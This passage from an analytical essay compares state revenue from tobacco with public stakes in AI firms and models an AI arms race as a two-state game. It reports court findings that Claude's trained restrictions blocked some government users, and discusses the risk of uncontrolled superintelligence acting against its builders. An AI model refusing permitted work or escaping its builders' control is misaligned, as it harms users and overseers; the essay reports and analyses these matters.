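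Loudoun went further in March 2025, when its elected supervisors ended a rule that had let developers build data centers in some areas without the board's approval. The county depends on data centers for revenue about twice as much as Britain depended on tobacco in 1950, so this is a strong exception to the idea that revenue prevents restriction. But the change applies only to future buildings. Operators still pay the tax on existing data centers and on the computers they keep replacing in them, so the county keeps that revenue, much as Colombia kept its oil revenue by leaving old contracts alone.

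California adopted one of the first laws aimed at the dangers of frontier AI while it was gaining more from the industry than any other state. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, when income tax collections were already running well ahead of forecasts. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation.

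Compliance costs these companies very little, however, so the state risked almost none of its revenue. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm and required them to be able to shut those models down. In his veto message he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but the reason he gave for the veto was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Either explanation fits his decision to sign SB 53, which was cheaper for the industry and drafted with his objections in mind. A law that delayed the release of new models would be a harder test of the state's willingness to regulate, because investors would have to lower their profit forecasts and California could start losing tax revenue while the bill was still in committee.

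## Government as shareholder in tobacco and AI companies

A government that owns companies in an industry, rather than only taxing them, also receives their profits and appoints their managers, and its regulator may be part of the same organisation as the companies. According to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025), at least 18 governments own some or all of a tobacco company, and these companies make more than half of the world's cigarettes. In the United States, politicians have begun to propose that the public own part of the AI industry too.

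### What ownership adds to a tax

Suppose a government owns a share *σ* of a cigarette maker. It collects the tax *t* on each pack and its share of the profit, which is the price *p* minus the tax and the cost *c* of making and selling the pack. Its income is

*R* = [*t* + *σ*(*p* − *c* − *t*)] × *Q*(*p*)

where *Q*(*p*) is again the number of taxed packs sold at that price. Take the earlier pack that sells for 10 with 6 of tax, and let it cost 2 to make and sell, which leaves 2 of profit. If an indoor smoking ban reduces sales by 10 packs, a government that only taxes cigarettes loses 60. One that owns a third of the company loses about 67, and one that owns all of it loses 80. Ownership makes the ban more expensive, but where taxes are already high the tax is still most of the loss.

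With full ownership (*σ* = 1), the tax cancels out and the formula becomes *R* = (*p* − *c*) × *Q*(*p*). A tax increase that does not change the shop price then only moves money from the state's company to the state's treasury, and gives smokers no added reason to smoke less.

However, the formula doesn't explain why a state monopoly would keep cigarettes cheap. If the price rises from 10 to 11.5 and sales fall from 100 packs to 94, a full owner's income rises from 800 to 893, so a government that wanted only money would raise the price. When a state monopoly resists doing so, the reason probably has more to do with who makes the decisions.

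### China's tobacco monopoly

The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration regulates China's tobacco industry, and the China National Tobacco Corporation, usually called China Tobacco, makes about 96 percent of the cigarettes sold in the country. The two are formally separate but share their leaders, staff and headquarters, as The Examination's *How China became addicted to its tobacco monopoly* describes. The same officials set quotas for tobacco farmers, license shops, choose the wording of health warnings and sell the cigarettes.

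China Tobacco generated $244 billion in profits and taxes in 2025, about 7 percent of government revenue, according to New York Times figures reported by NDTV. General budget revenue was 21.6 trillion yuan, according to MNI's *China Sees Less Fiscal Revenue In 2025*, so the full $244 billion would be closer to 8 percent. The difference may be profit the company kept. The share was about 6 percent in 2018, a record low, Sixth Tone reports. It has risen since, while local governments have lost much of their income from selling land.

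Cigarette consumption rose by 39 percent in China between 2003 and 2023 and fell by 26 percent in the rest of the world, according to Dong's *Xi Jinping Quit Smoking. China Still Cannot* (2026). The amount of money the government gets from tobacco can't be the whole explanation, because Britain got about twice as large a share of its revenue from tobacco in 1950 as China does and still went on to restrict smoking.

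China Tobacco has had a formal say in the rules meant to restrict it. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a draft law that would have banned smoking in indoor public places and required large graphic warnings on packs. Every ministry had to approve the draft, which gave China Tobacco and its parent ministry a veto, where a private company could only have lobbied. They refused to approve it, and the law never passed.

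Campaigners then turned to the cities. When Chongqing was preparing a smoking ban in 2020, the head of China Tobacco visited the city's leaders. The ban they adopted a month later let restaurants, hotels and bars set aside smoking areas. Xining passed a full ban that year. According to two people in Chinese public health who spoke to The Examination, China Tobacco fired its top executive in Xining as an example to others. By 2023, only 16 percent of China's population lived under a smoking ban that met international standards, against an official target of 30 percent for 2022.

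China raised its cigarette taxes in May 2009, when the financial crisis had cut public revenue, but the government forbade any change in retail prices, so the state tobacco monopoly gave up some of its wholesale margin. In May 2015 the government raised the tax again and let retail prices go up by about 10 percent. *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses monthly sales from 2000 to 2017 to estimate that the 2009 rise reduced consumption per person by 1.3 percent and the 2015 rise by 10 percent. Beijing tightened its indoor smoking rules at about the time of the second rise, so the 10 percent may include some of that effect.

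The government hasn't repeated the 2015 increase, and a pack still costs only about $3 on average. China Tobacco instead earns more by selling expensive brands to the middle class while keeping the cheapest packs at around 40 cents. This gives it much of the benefit of a higher price without losing poorer smokers.

State ownership also makes the industry harder to stigmatize, because criticizing China Tobacco means criticizing the government. Chinese newspapers and anti-smoking groups have become much more restrained since political controls tightened in the late 2010s. Smokers joke that they are helping to build warships, since tobacco brings in nearly as much as the official defence budget.

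But the state can also create disapproval of smoking when its leaders want to. In late 2013, soon after Xi Jinping took power, the government barred officials from buying cigarettes with public money and from smoking in public places. Xu and colleagues estimate that these rules reduced consumption by 5 percent, several times the effect of the 2009 tax. Researchers at the Communist Party's training school had also called tobacco the country's "No. 1 killer" and recommended splitting the regulator from the company, which the leadership never did.

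### Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

Article 5.3 of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which governments agreed in 2003 under the World Health Organization, addresses this conflict of interest. Governments must protect their tobacco health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. Campaigners wanted the rule because private companies had spent decades lobbying against controls and misleading politicians about the harm tobacco does.

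Under the treaty's later guidelines, officials should meet the tobacco industry only when necessary to regulate it, and should do so openly. Governments should refuse partnerships with tobacco companies and give them no special benefits. They should treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other and leave its executives out of their delegations to treaty meetings. The guidelines aren't binding, and the treaty has no real means of enforcement.

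China has ignored most of this. Chinese tobacco executives helped negotiate the treaty and have sat in the country's delegations since. China Tobacco made 128 recommendations on the draft text, and the government adopted 51 of them in its negotiating position. The company's staff then helped proofread the Chinese translation, which replaced "shall" with a word closer to "should" in 68 places. The company and its parent ministry received two seats between them on the committee that carries out the treaty in China, and the health ministry received one.

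Japan and Lebanon have similar conflicts. The Examination reports that Japan's foreign ministry complained about higher taxes in Bangladesh that affected Japan Tobacco's business there, and that lobbying by Lebanon's state monopoly stalled picture warnings. Article 5.3 was written with outside companies in mind and is much harder to apply when the finance ministry itself has the vested interest.

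### Vietnam, Japan and Ethiopia

In Vietnam, the conflict was between ministries. For *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* (2011), Higashi, Khuong and colleagues interviewed officials and campaigners in early 2010, while the health ministry was drafting a tobacco law. The trade ministry controlled Vinataba, the state company that made more than half of the country's cigarettes, and called the draft one-sided. The finance ministry tended to agree with the trade ministry. One finance official said tobacco supplied 15 percent of government revenue and warned that higher taxes would increase smuggling, an argument private companies have used elsewhere.

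Even health officials had started to make the industry's case. They talked of seeing the full picture, and one thought the next tax rise should wait two or three years because the last had come in 2008. Higashi and colleagues also surveyed members and staff of the National Assembly at two briefings on the law. Fewer than half knew that tobacco killed more people than AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis combined. The results are only a rough guide to opinion in the government, because Vinataba refused to be interviewed and the 102 survey respondents were self-selected. State ownership delayed and softened the law, but Vietnam passed it in 2012, with picture warnings on half of each pack.

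Japanese law requires the government to hold more than a third of Japan Tobacco, which is enough to block major decisions such as a merger. The minimum was half until parliament lowered it after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami so that the government could sell shares to pay for rebuilding. The government's roughly 667 million shares earned it about 130 billion yen in dividends for 2024, at 194 yen a share. Tobacco taxes bring in roughly 2 trillion yen a year, so the government would keep nearly all of its financial interest in smoking even if it sold every share. The finance ministry both holds the shares and administers the tobacco business law, which lists the sound development of the industry among its aims.

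Ethiopia did sell most of the tobacco monopoly it had held since 1942. Erku and Tesfaye (2019), in *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia*, blame the monopoly and a lack of political will for the ten years the country took to ratify the treaty after signing it in 2004. Japan Tobacco's international arm bought 40 percent of the company in 2016 for $510 million and about 30 percent more in 2017 for $434 million, according to Hirpa, Ralston and colleagues (2022), in *‘They have a right to participate as a stakeholder’*. In 2019 parliament unanimously passed one of the strictest tobacco laws in Africa, which banned tobacco sales to people under 21 and all tobacco advertising, and limited officials' contact with the industry.

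Ethiopia ratified the tobacco control treaty in 2014 and issued its first full set of controls in 2015, when the state still owned most of the tobacco company, so the case doesn't prove that a government regulates more freely once it has sold its shares. The sale also gave the industry new rights. Mengesha, Brolan and Gartner (2023) obtained the sale contract and describe it in *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference*. Under the contract, the company kept its monopoly until December 2025, should be consulted on any new tobacco tax or law, and would work with customs officers against smuggling. The company then claimed that smuggled cigarettes had 45 percent of the market, and officials repeated the figure when they debated the tobacco tax.

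A government that sells a monopoly has a reason to agree to such terms, because buyers will pay more for a company whose future profits look safe. The government then has to choose between keeping its promises to the buyer and protecting health.

### Does state ownership weaken tobacco control?

Hogg, Hill and Collin (2016), in *State-ownership of tobacco industry*, reviewed what researchers and policymakers had written about state-owned tobacco companies. Some think the conflict between profit and health is inherent, so a state that owns a tobacco company will always protect it. Others think the conflict depends on how the government is organised. Hogg, Hill and Collin cite China and Thailand as contrasting examples, and recommend moving responsibility for tobacco control away from the officials who oversee the company rather than selling the company.

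Thailand's state tobacco company competes mainly with Philip Morris International, the maker of Marlboro. Government officials sit on its board, as in China, but the company has no seat on the committee that sets tobacco policy. Thailand has raised cigarette taxes and required graphic warnings and plain packaging. The state company's sales fell by half between 2013 and 2022. Smoking fell by less, because some smokers switched to foreign brands, which cut their prices after a 2017 tax reform. The government kept its strict policy even as its own company lost customers.

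Foreign competition may have made this easier. Thailand banned most foreign cigarettes until a 1990 trade ruling forced it to let them in. An advertising ban then hurt newcomers that needed to introduce their brands more than it hurt a state monopoly that smokers already knew, so health officials and the state company could both support it, for different reasons.

Comparisons between countries give mixed evidence on whether state ownership sustains smoking. The Examination found that cigarette sales rose from 2018 to 2023 in China, Egypt and Laos, which all had state-owned tobacco companies, while sales fell worldwide. But smoking is at least as persistent in Indonesia, where private companies dominate, and in Turkey, which sold its state cigarette maker to British American Tobacco in 2008. When several former Soviet states privatized their monopolies without effective controls, consumption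 rose sharply because the new owners were better at selling cigarettes.

The report *Contradictions and Conflicts* found no clear difference in health policy or disease between countries with and without large state holdings, according to FinChannel. A foundation financed by Philip Morris International reportedly funded the report. A simple comparison also can't separate the effect of ownership from that of income, culture or the strength of the health ministry, and nobody seems to have done a study that can. The case histories suggest that state ownership gives an industry a better position inside government, and that the size of this advantage depends on whether the owner also writes the rules.

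### A monopoly that closes itself down

Some public health researchers would use state ownership to end smoking. A private company has to keep selling cigarettes because its shareholders expect profits. A government can tell its own company to sell less every year, without having to buy out other owners or fight them in court. The state alcohol monopolies of Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden already work somewhat like this. They limit the number of shops and their opening hours, offer no discounts, and are credited with keeping drinking well below the EU average.

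Alaouie, Branston and Bloomfield (2022), in *The Lebanese Regie state-owned tobacco monopoly*, found seven proposals for a public body of this kind, none of which any country has tried. In one, a non-profit organisation would take over the cigarette makers entirely. In another, an agency would auction a shrinking quota of tobacco to manufacturers, bringing sales close to zero within ten years. Several would place a public buyer between the makers and the shops, so companies could no longer market their own brands.

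Alaouie and colleagues compared these plans with the Regie, Lebanon's existing monopoly. The Regie is legally at some distance from the government, but its general manager, in place since 1993, and recent finance ministers have come from the party of the speaker of parliament. The Regie also pays the salaries of the commissioner and the auditor who are supposed to supervise it. To prevent this, the proposals include independent boards, published decisions and a fixed date for ending sales, and some would reduce the treasury's tobacco revenue on a schedule. Any later government that was short of money could remove those safeguards. The colonial opium monopolies, which governments also presented as steps towards prohibition, lasted for decades.

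### Public stakes in AI companies

Public ownership of AI companies came under active discussion in the United States in 2026. President Trump raised the idea in remarks in June. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a 50 percent levy on AI companies, payable in shares. OpenAI reportedly offered a public stake of 5 percent.

In a 2021 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that large American companies should give shares worth 2.5 percent of their value every year to a fund that would pay all adult citizens. The US government has started to buy stakes in technology companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, using grants that Congress had already approved.

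Supporters of government shareholding want the public to share in the gains from AI. If AI replaces many workers, income will move from wages to profits, and people who own no shares will miss out. A public fund holding shares in AI companies would give them part of those profits. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and the dividend is among the state's most popular programmes. Shares also suit a young industry better than a profits tax does, because a company can become very valuable years before it reports a profit.

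They also hope that ownership would give the public a voice in how companies develop AI. Its influence would depend more on the terms of the shares than on their number. The US government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In 2021, a Chinese state investor bought only 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China but gained the right to name one of its three directors. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would bring little influence by itself, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors under the structure adopted in October 2025. A 50 percent stake with ordinary votes could let the government block a new model, or order slower development, without passing a law.

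### How much a stake would be worth

News reports can make a stake look far larger than it is by comparing its value with a yearly budget. The government can spend that value only once, by selling the shares, and the shares bring in much less each year. The table compares a company worth $1 trillion with federal revenue of about $5.2 trillion in 2025. It assumes that the fund can spend 3 percent of its value a year, the rate Norway uses for its oil fund.

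| Public stake | One-time value | Value as a share of one year's revenue | Yearly income at 3% | Income as a share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 billion | about 1% | $1.5 billion | 0.03% |
| 50% | $500 billion | almost 10% | $15 billion | 0.3% |

The larger stake would pay each American about $44 a year, and the smaller one less than $5. Even these sums assume the shares earn a return the fund can spend. If the company pays no dividend, as is usual while a company is still borrowing to build data centers, the fund would have to sell shares to get cash.

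To be as important to the US government as China Tobacco is to China's, a fund would have to supply about 7 percent of federal revenue, or $364 billion a year. If it yielded 3 percent a year, the fund would need about $12 trillion in assets, equivalent to a half stake in companies worth a combined $24 trillion.

The government already has a financial claim on these companies, because a 21 percent corporate tax works much like a 21 percent share of taxable profits without any votes. If all profits were taxable, the 5 percent stake that OpenAI reportedly offered would raise the government's total share only to about 25 percent, since the stake would apply to profits after tax. The 50 percent stake under Sanders's levy would raise the total to about 60 percent, nearly triple the current share.

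### Would a fund protect the companies?

Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and technology at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, objects that a fund may shield AI companies from regulation. A government that owns AI shares loses money when it passes a law that lowers their price. If the risk of closure cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a quarter, as in the earlier example, the public would lose $12.5 billion if it held a 5 percent stake and $125 billion if it held 50 percent.

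Federal revenue is large enough to absorb either loss, but politicians might still find it hard to accept. People notice when a dividend paid in their own name shrinks, and opponents of a safety law could tell every household how much money it would lose. In 2003, a payment worth roughly half a percent of the American states' combined general budgets was enough to get their attorneys general to support Philip Morris in court.

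Zuckerman's objection applies to stigma campaigns as well as regulation. It is hard to call an industry disreputable when every citizen owns part of it, and a company that has given shares to the public can present its success as the country's own. A company could gain a good deal of protection from stigma by voluntarily giving away only 5 percent of its shares. A share sale gave Ethiopia's tobacco company the right to be consulted on new laws, and an AI company could ask for something similar in return for its shares.

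The tobacco cases don't show that public ownership must end this way. Thailand's government let its own tobacco company shrink, and Norway's fund sold some of its oil shares. Keeping the owner out of the regulator's decisions seems to matter most. For AI, the fund's managers would have no part in writing safety rules, and the regulator's budget wouldn't depend on the fund's returns. The fund could also reduce the public's exposure by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of others. But the public would then lose its votes in the AI companies, and with them any direct say over what they build.

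## AI as military power

Singapore's colonial government could save up for the loss of its opium revenue because interest on the savings could replace the duty dollar for dollar. No government can save up for the loss of a military lead this way, because the size of that loss depends on what rival states do. Ending cigarette sales costs a treasury about the same whether or not the neighbouring country also ends them. Giving up a weapon may leave a country almost as secure as before if its rivals give it up too, but open to attack if they don't.

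Falling behind in AI is harder to escape than even an energy shortage. A country that loses a gas supplier can look for another or burn a different fuel, but a country that falls behind in AI has to catch up, persuade its rival to slow down, or rely on other weapons.

### A game between two states

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to continue developing frontier AI or halt. The numbers below are invented and use the same unit.

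- A state that continues gains 2 from ordinary uses such as economic growth.
- If it continues alone, it gains another 3 from its lead.
- A state that halts while its rival continues loses 6, on the assumption that falling behind hurts more than being ahead helps.
- Each state's programme brings an expected harm of *h* to both states. This is the chance that the programme produces superintelligence that nobody can control, multiplied by the damage to each state. If the damage is 100, an *h* of 2 means a 2 percent chance.

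Each state gets 0 if both halt and 2 − 2*h* if both continue. A state that continues alone gets 5 − *h*, and its rival gets −6 − *h*.

| Expected harm *h* | Both halt | It continues alone | Only its rival continues | Both continue | A state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | −8 | −2 | Continue, whatever the rival does |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | −12 | −10 | Do the same as the rival |
| 10 | 0 | −5 | −16 | −18 | Halt, whatever the rival does |

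When *h* is 2, a state whose rival continues gets −2 by continuing and −8 by halting. If the rival halts, the state gets 3 by continuing and 0 by halting. Continuing is better in both cases, so both states continue and get −2 each, although they would get 0 each if both halted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to halt doesn't solve it because each state would gain by breaking it.

When *h* is 6, a lead is no longer worth having. A state that expects its rival to halt prefers to halt too, because continuing alone would bring it −1 rather than 0. But if it expects the rival to continue, it will also continue, because −10 is better than −12. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Joint restraint can last, but only if the states trust each other enough. If *q* is the chance that the rival halts, halting is better when −12(1 − *q*) is greater than −*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or when *q* is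 above two-thirds.

When *h* is 10, a second programme would add more danger than it was worth, so each state would halt without a treaty, even if its rival continued.

Officials who choose to race must believe that a lead in AI would bring real power over rivals and that they would probably stay in control of what they built. Officials who prefer joint restraint must believe that uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both the country that built it and its enemies, and that this is likely enough to outweigh the lead. They must also expect the rival government to agree. If one government put *h* at 2 and the other at 6, the less worried government would keep racing, and the more worried one would then race too.

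The game leaves out smaller steps, such as slowing down, as well as real governments' ability to watch each other for years and respond. It also assumes that both programmes are equally dangerous. A government that thinks its own programme is much safer than its rival's may want to win the race to prevent a disaster, so fear of superintelligence can also be a reason to hurry.

Making AI companies disreputable doesn't by itself change any number in the table, because voters who despise a company may still want their army to have its product if an enemy has something similar. But if a campaign convinces officials that the technology endangers whoever builds it, *h* rises. Then *S*, the security lost through restraint in the earlier rule, shrinks or even becomes negative, as it did for the tsar who thought a sober army would fight better.

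### What the American and Chinese governments say

American officials describe AI as a race that they are winning and must keep winning. In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House wrote that the country must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to remain the leading military power. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. The memo's first heading is "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the memo calls the change "a race" and says the military must build on its lead over its adversaries. Hegseth also told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, which may not do what its users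 intend. In the game, that amounts to believing that *h* is low compared with the harm from falling behind.

Chinese documents mention rivals more guardedly but set out a similar military aim. In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended that the next five-year plan speed up the development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces, and of ways to counter them. A month later, the government used a white paper on arms control to ask major powers to be prudent and responsible in their military use of AI. Official publications also warn about losing control of AI, but the military programme has gone ahead.

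These documents are good evidence of what each government wants others to think, but weaker evidence of how much AI adds to military power, because defence ministries gain budget and influence when a technology looks decisive. Still, an exaggerated belief in AI's military value can block restrictions just as effectively as an accurate belief.

### What they are buying

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and in July it signed agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Together these were worth roughly a tenth of a percent of one year's defence budget, but spending is a poor measure of how much the military depends on AI. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov. Officials also confirmed that the military used AI in its war with Iran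 (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*), but said that humans made the final decisions.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026) quotes him as promising "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history". The new command would be the military's twelfth combatant command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that creating it requires authorization from Congress. Under a memo of 30 November, it would begin operating on 1 October 2027. The officials in charge planned to consult Congress about its powers by the end of December and to send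 the president their choice of commander by 7 January. They wrote that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't legislate.

China's military is buying from the country's AI industry. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, around a dozen military tenders referred to models from DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou. At a parade in Beijing that September, the army showed uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and four-legged robots.

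Much of this equipment doesn't depend on frontier AI. The new American command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", according to the memo that Vincent obtained, and a cheap drone can recognize a tank with a small model that runs on the drone's own chip. A ban on training more capable general-purpose systems wouldn't affect most such drones. The military case for frontier AI rests more on hacking, intelligence analysis and planning, and on the fear that a rival will build something far more capable. Officials overstate *S* when they count every drone as a reason to protect the frontier companies.

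### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them. By early 2026 its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address.

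In the January strategy memo, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth was prepared to treat Claude as either a danger or a necessity. He would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label more typically given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

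Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included safeguards. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

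Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said, "I think we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that it offered for defensive work. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

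The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so two courts heard the dispute. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing its views, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. The government had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin found that the company couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She also held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

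Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but a supplier of critical AI shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses.

The federal appeals court in Washington largely accepted that argument under the other law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic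 PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users more than once. He added that the two sides had recently disputed whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. He concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation.

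The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and this difference may have mattered. The judges also interpreted some of the same events differently. Lin noted that when Claude refused requests from a federal health agency, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

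The Pentagon can now keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order for contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

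The government condemned Anthropic for setting limits on what its product would do, whereas in most of the earlier cases campaigners condemned an industry for the harm it did and officials defended it. Hegseth and Trump used the language of a stigma campaign, accusing the company of betrayal and selfishness. Anthropic told the court that the penalties, if restored, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Other companies now know what a refusal can cost, which makes it harder for a norm of restraint to start inside the industry.

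The dispute also suggests that the Pentagon needs the AI industry more than it needs any one company in it. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because, as he told Amodei, he had many other vendors. Similarly, Europe could break with Russian gas while still needing gas. But Claude wasn't perfectly replaceable, since the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it and kept negotiating. Hegseth's threat would have been weaker if every leading company had insisted on the same two limits.

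This was a dispute between one administration and one company over contract terms, and neither side wanted the military to stop using AI. It is therefore weak evidence of how the government would treat a popular campaign against the whole industry. But it shows that officials can attack an AI company fiercely without weakening their commitment to AI.

### Biological weapons

States have renounced weapons that had military value, sometimes without waiting for their rivals. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The country had spent more than two decades developing them and had tested them at sea, but germs act slowly and spread unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also saw that biological weapons were cheap enough for much poorer countries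 to copy, so a strong norm against them would protect the United States, which had the largest conventional and nuclear forces.

In the game's terms, a substitute had made falling behind much less harmful, and biological weapons were dangerous to their owner. The United States could therefore halt its own programme whatever the Soviet Union did. This was fortunate, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

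The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, who later moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Because the Soviets had no way to check, Nixon's restraint didn't make Soviet restraint more likely.

### Landmines

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines spread without the United States, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. The five had accepted the norm when an invasion seemed unlikely. *S* rose once their governments thought they might have to defend a long border against a much larger army, and they wanted to be able to use mines again.

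More than 150 countries remain in the treaty, so the norm still has wide support, but most of them face no threat comparable to the one facing Russia's neighbours. The absence of Russia, China and the United States mattered little to most members, but it was decisive for Russia's neighbours because the treaty restricted them and not their stronger neighbour, so it didn't reduce their need for the weapon.

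### Nuclear weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in a 1999 article and a 2007 book, both titled *The Nuclear Taboo*, that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although neither could have retaliated in kind. She found that American leaders increasingly regarded nuclear use as something a civilized country doesn't do. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained of a "tabu" on atomic weapons that he wanted to destroy, which suggests he already felt bound by it.

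Others doubt that the taboo is so strong. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that a majority of Americans in their survey would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may also have avoided using nuclear weapons because conventional bombs were sufficient, or because they didn't want to encourage other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Even if Tannenwald is right about the past, the taboo may depend more on leaders than on the public.

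The taboo on using nuclear weapons never extended to owning them. Nine states have them, and their governments describe them as the foundation of their security. More than seventy countries have joined a 2017 treaty that bans possession as well as use, but no nuclear-armed state has. Governments still give contracts to the companies that build warheads and submarines, and still meet with their executives. Disapproval of using a weapon can therefore become very strong without delegitimizing the industry that makes it.

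Governments might accept a similar taboo on some uses of AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides gave up little, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. But a taboo on use works only if the owner can decide not to use the weapon. A warhead stays in its silo until someone orders a launch, while people who fear superintelligence worry that it could act against its builders' wishes. For them, a norm that let states build superintelligence and banned only its misuse would come too late.

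### Substitutes and inspection for AI

Nuclear weapons might also make it safer to fall behind in AI, as they made it safer for the United States to give up biological weapons. A country that can destroy its attacker's cities doesn't need to match every weapon the attacker has. This protection would fail if AI helped a rival find hidden submarines or disable missile launch systems, and a government may fear that superintelligence would do both. States could also keep improving drones and narrow military software while they halted the development of more general systems. They would then give up less military capability in a joint halt, but this would not protect a country whose rival broke the agreement and succeeded in building a more general system.

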